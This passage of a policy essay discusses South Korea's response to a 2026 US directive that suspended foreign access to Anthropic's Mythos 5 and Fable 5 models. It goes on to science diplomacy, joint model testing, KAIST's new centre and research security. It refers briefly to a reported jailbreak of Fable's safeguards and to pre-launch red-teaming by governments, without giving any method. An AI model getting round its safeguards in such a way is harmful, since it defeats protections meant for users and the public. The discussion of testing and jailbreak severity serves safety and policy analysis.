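Events in June 2026 showed Korea how much its position mattered. Anthropic's Mythos 5 can find software vulnerabilities at an expert level, and Fable 5 is a version with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted institutions, through its Project Glasswing programme. A few Korean organisations, including the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung, got access early that month, according to Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*.

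On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by switching the models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government didn't publish the order. Its terms are therefore known mainly through the company.

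Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had apparently learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Nam also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access.

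The control lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the US let Anthropic restore Mythos to approved American organisations. Bove (2026) counted more than 100 of them in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Korea still had no access. The US lifted the control on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Ahn Se-jun of iNews24 reported on 1 July that the Korean partners in Glasswing still didn't know when their access to Mythos would resume.

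Korean officials concluded that it could happen again. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wrote in June that Korea should keep cooperating with other countries while building its own capability. He repeated the warning in August as the new standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, saying that unequal access to leading models "could cause gaps in national capabilities" (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said more bluntly that a country without its own AI ends up depending on someone else, as Sim Ji-hye of the news agency Newsis reported.

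In July, Bae announced a security-focused model for the public sector. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) linked the plan to fears of losing access to foreign models. In October, the government said it would put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.1 billion at 1,500 won to the dollar) into a separate frontier project, according to *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026). That is less than a third of the Blueprint's projected cost for a single leading cluster in 2027. The project is due to start in March 2027, but *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) found it unclear how it would divide the work with the existing programme for a national foundation model.

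The episode supports the Blueprint's diagnosis rather well, since an ally of the United States experienced a cut-off less than seven months after the Blueprint warned of one. Korea's response so far looks more like the national route that the Blueprint describes as too expensive for one country, though the budget doesn't rule out joining a partnership later.

It also weakens the hopeful view of Korean leverage, because Korea dominates memory chips but did not get an exemption. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that Korea should use its chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner with continued access. He was describing a way to bargain before the next control, and two weeks was probably too short to test it. In July President Lee Jae Myung hosted a summit in San Francisco with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Seoul is trying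 something like this.

The episode weakens the market premise most. Miailhe pictured large markets setting conditions for AI companies, but the supplier's government closed the markets and then negotiated their reopening with the company. Anthropic promised to give US authorities early access to its future models, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Other countries may end up using a scale they had little part in writing.

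### How science diplomacy could work on AI

*Korea's science diplomacy in the age of technopolitics* (Park Jin, 2026) counts scientific advice to diplomats as science diplomacy, along with research cooperation and the diplomacy that makes it possible. Park Jin is a former foreign minister of Korea and now an invited professor at KAIST. Four kinds of work seem most practical for AI.

In **joint model testing**, institutes in different countries run the same tests on the same version of a model and compare the results. If the scores differ, they can check whether the cause is the language, the wording of the questions or the marking. The testing of Fable 5 before its launch came fairly close to this. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers all attacked the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes no common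 protocol, so the testers may have worked separately. The testing also didn't settle how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and Anthropic and the US government later disagreed about this.

**Shared risk assessments.** Scientists from many countries review the evidence together so that governments can argue from the same account of it. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the best-known example. The Blueprint cites the report's October 2025 update when discussing AI systems that could match or surpass the best human AI researchers. These assessments can narrow disagreements about facts, but governments still have to decide how much risk to accept.

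**Technical standards.** A shared standard lets a company document its system once and use that documentation in several countries. Tran describes how Singapore links the OECD's ethical principles, ISO's technical standards and ASEAN's data protection rules in one framework. Singapore first issued its model framework for AI governance in 2019, and industry groups have since used it as a template. Singapore is a good precedent for Korea because it gained this influence without a frontier model or a large home market.

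**Research exchange.** The Netherlands pays academics to work in its embassies on questions the diplomats choose. In UNU-MERIT's *Exploring AI, Diplomacy, and Multilateralism in Korea*, Michal Natorski describes studying Korean AI policy from the embassy in Seoul, where he did more than 30 interviews and met officials and military staff whom outside researchers rarely reach. On a larger scale, Korea is the first Asian country associated with Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

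Korea and the Netherlands held a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, and Natorski's fellowship overlapped with the preparations. Park Jin reports that 61 countries adopted the summit's "Blueprint for Action". The two governments also proposed the first UN resolution on military AI. Natorski acknowledges that the summit documents are only declarations, but the partnership is the clearest case of two middle powers putting an AI question on the global agenda.

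### KAIST's Center for Science Diplomacy

KAIST wants to host more of this work. It launched its Center for Science Diplomacy with a forum on 13 May 2026. Bong-kwan Jun directs the centre, and Park Jin chairs its advisory committee. The centre is meant to secure technological sovereignty and strengthen global cooperation. These aims can conflict, as the rules against foreign components in Korea's national model show.

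One of the forum's two discussions covered technological sovereignty and cooperation in the AI era, and the other covered health, ageing and sustainability. Ambassadors from the EU, Singapore, Sweden, Mongolia, Tanzania and several other countries planned to attend. The advance list included neither the US nor China, although KAIST was still talking to more embassies. The announcement doesn't mention Kim or describe any programme of model testing or standards work, so the centre's role in AI safety is still mostly a possibility.

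Park Jin has more specific proposals for the government. He wants a national strategy for science diplomacy with a central coordinating body, and more science and technology officers in Korean embassies. He also proposes a permanent platform for scientists, companies and diplomats, modelled on the Geneva foundation GESDA. The KAIST centre would be an obvious candidate to host it, so he has a stake in this proposal. But he reasonably worries that the two prominent AI summits Korea has hosted will remain one-off events unless somebody has the job of following them up.

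### Research security and rivalry

Safety research on advanced models produces dangerous information. A full report on a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it, and a proper test may require access that would help a competitor copy the model. So governments and companies have good reasons to limit what they share.

Institutes can share less sensitive material, such as test methods and severity scores, while keeping the working attacks to themselves. Abecassis and colleagues point to a French and British collaboration on federated learning, in which several computing centres train a shared model while each keeps control of its own data. They also propose letting countries join their partnership at different levels according to the security risk, and writing rules for shared trade secrets into the founding agreement. These measures should work reasonably well among allies, but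 they do less for a country that other members don't trust at all.

Miailhe responds to the rivalry between the US and China by arguing that middle powers can build testing and reporting systems that work whatever the superpowers do. Natorski argues more modestly that international forums let countries learn from each other and build trust, even when some try to avoid the discussion. Park Jin would manage the risks of sensitive technology with China while keeping channels open on climate change, public health and AI safety.

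Park Jin's line between safety and sensitive technology is hard to draw. Natorski says AI is inherently dual-use, and Mythos 5 is a good example, because the ability that helps a defender find a flaw also helps an attacker. Talks with Chinese researchers could probably cover incident reporting, general test methods and ways of keeping a model under human control. Detailed results on hacking or weapons would be much harder to share.

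Korea also has to consider how the US would view such talks. Lim expects the US to reserve its best models for trusted countries with extremely rigorous cybersecurity. If American officials saw Korea's talks with Chinese laboratories as a source of leaks, Korea could lose the access it needs to test those models. It would be safer for Korea to agree with the US beforehand on which topics it can discuss, though China might then wonder whether Korea was speaking for the US.
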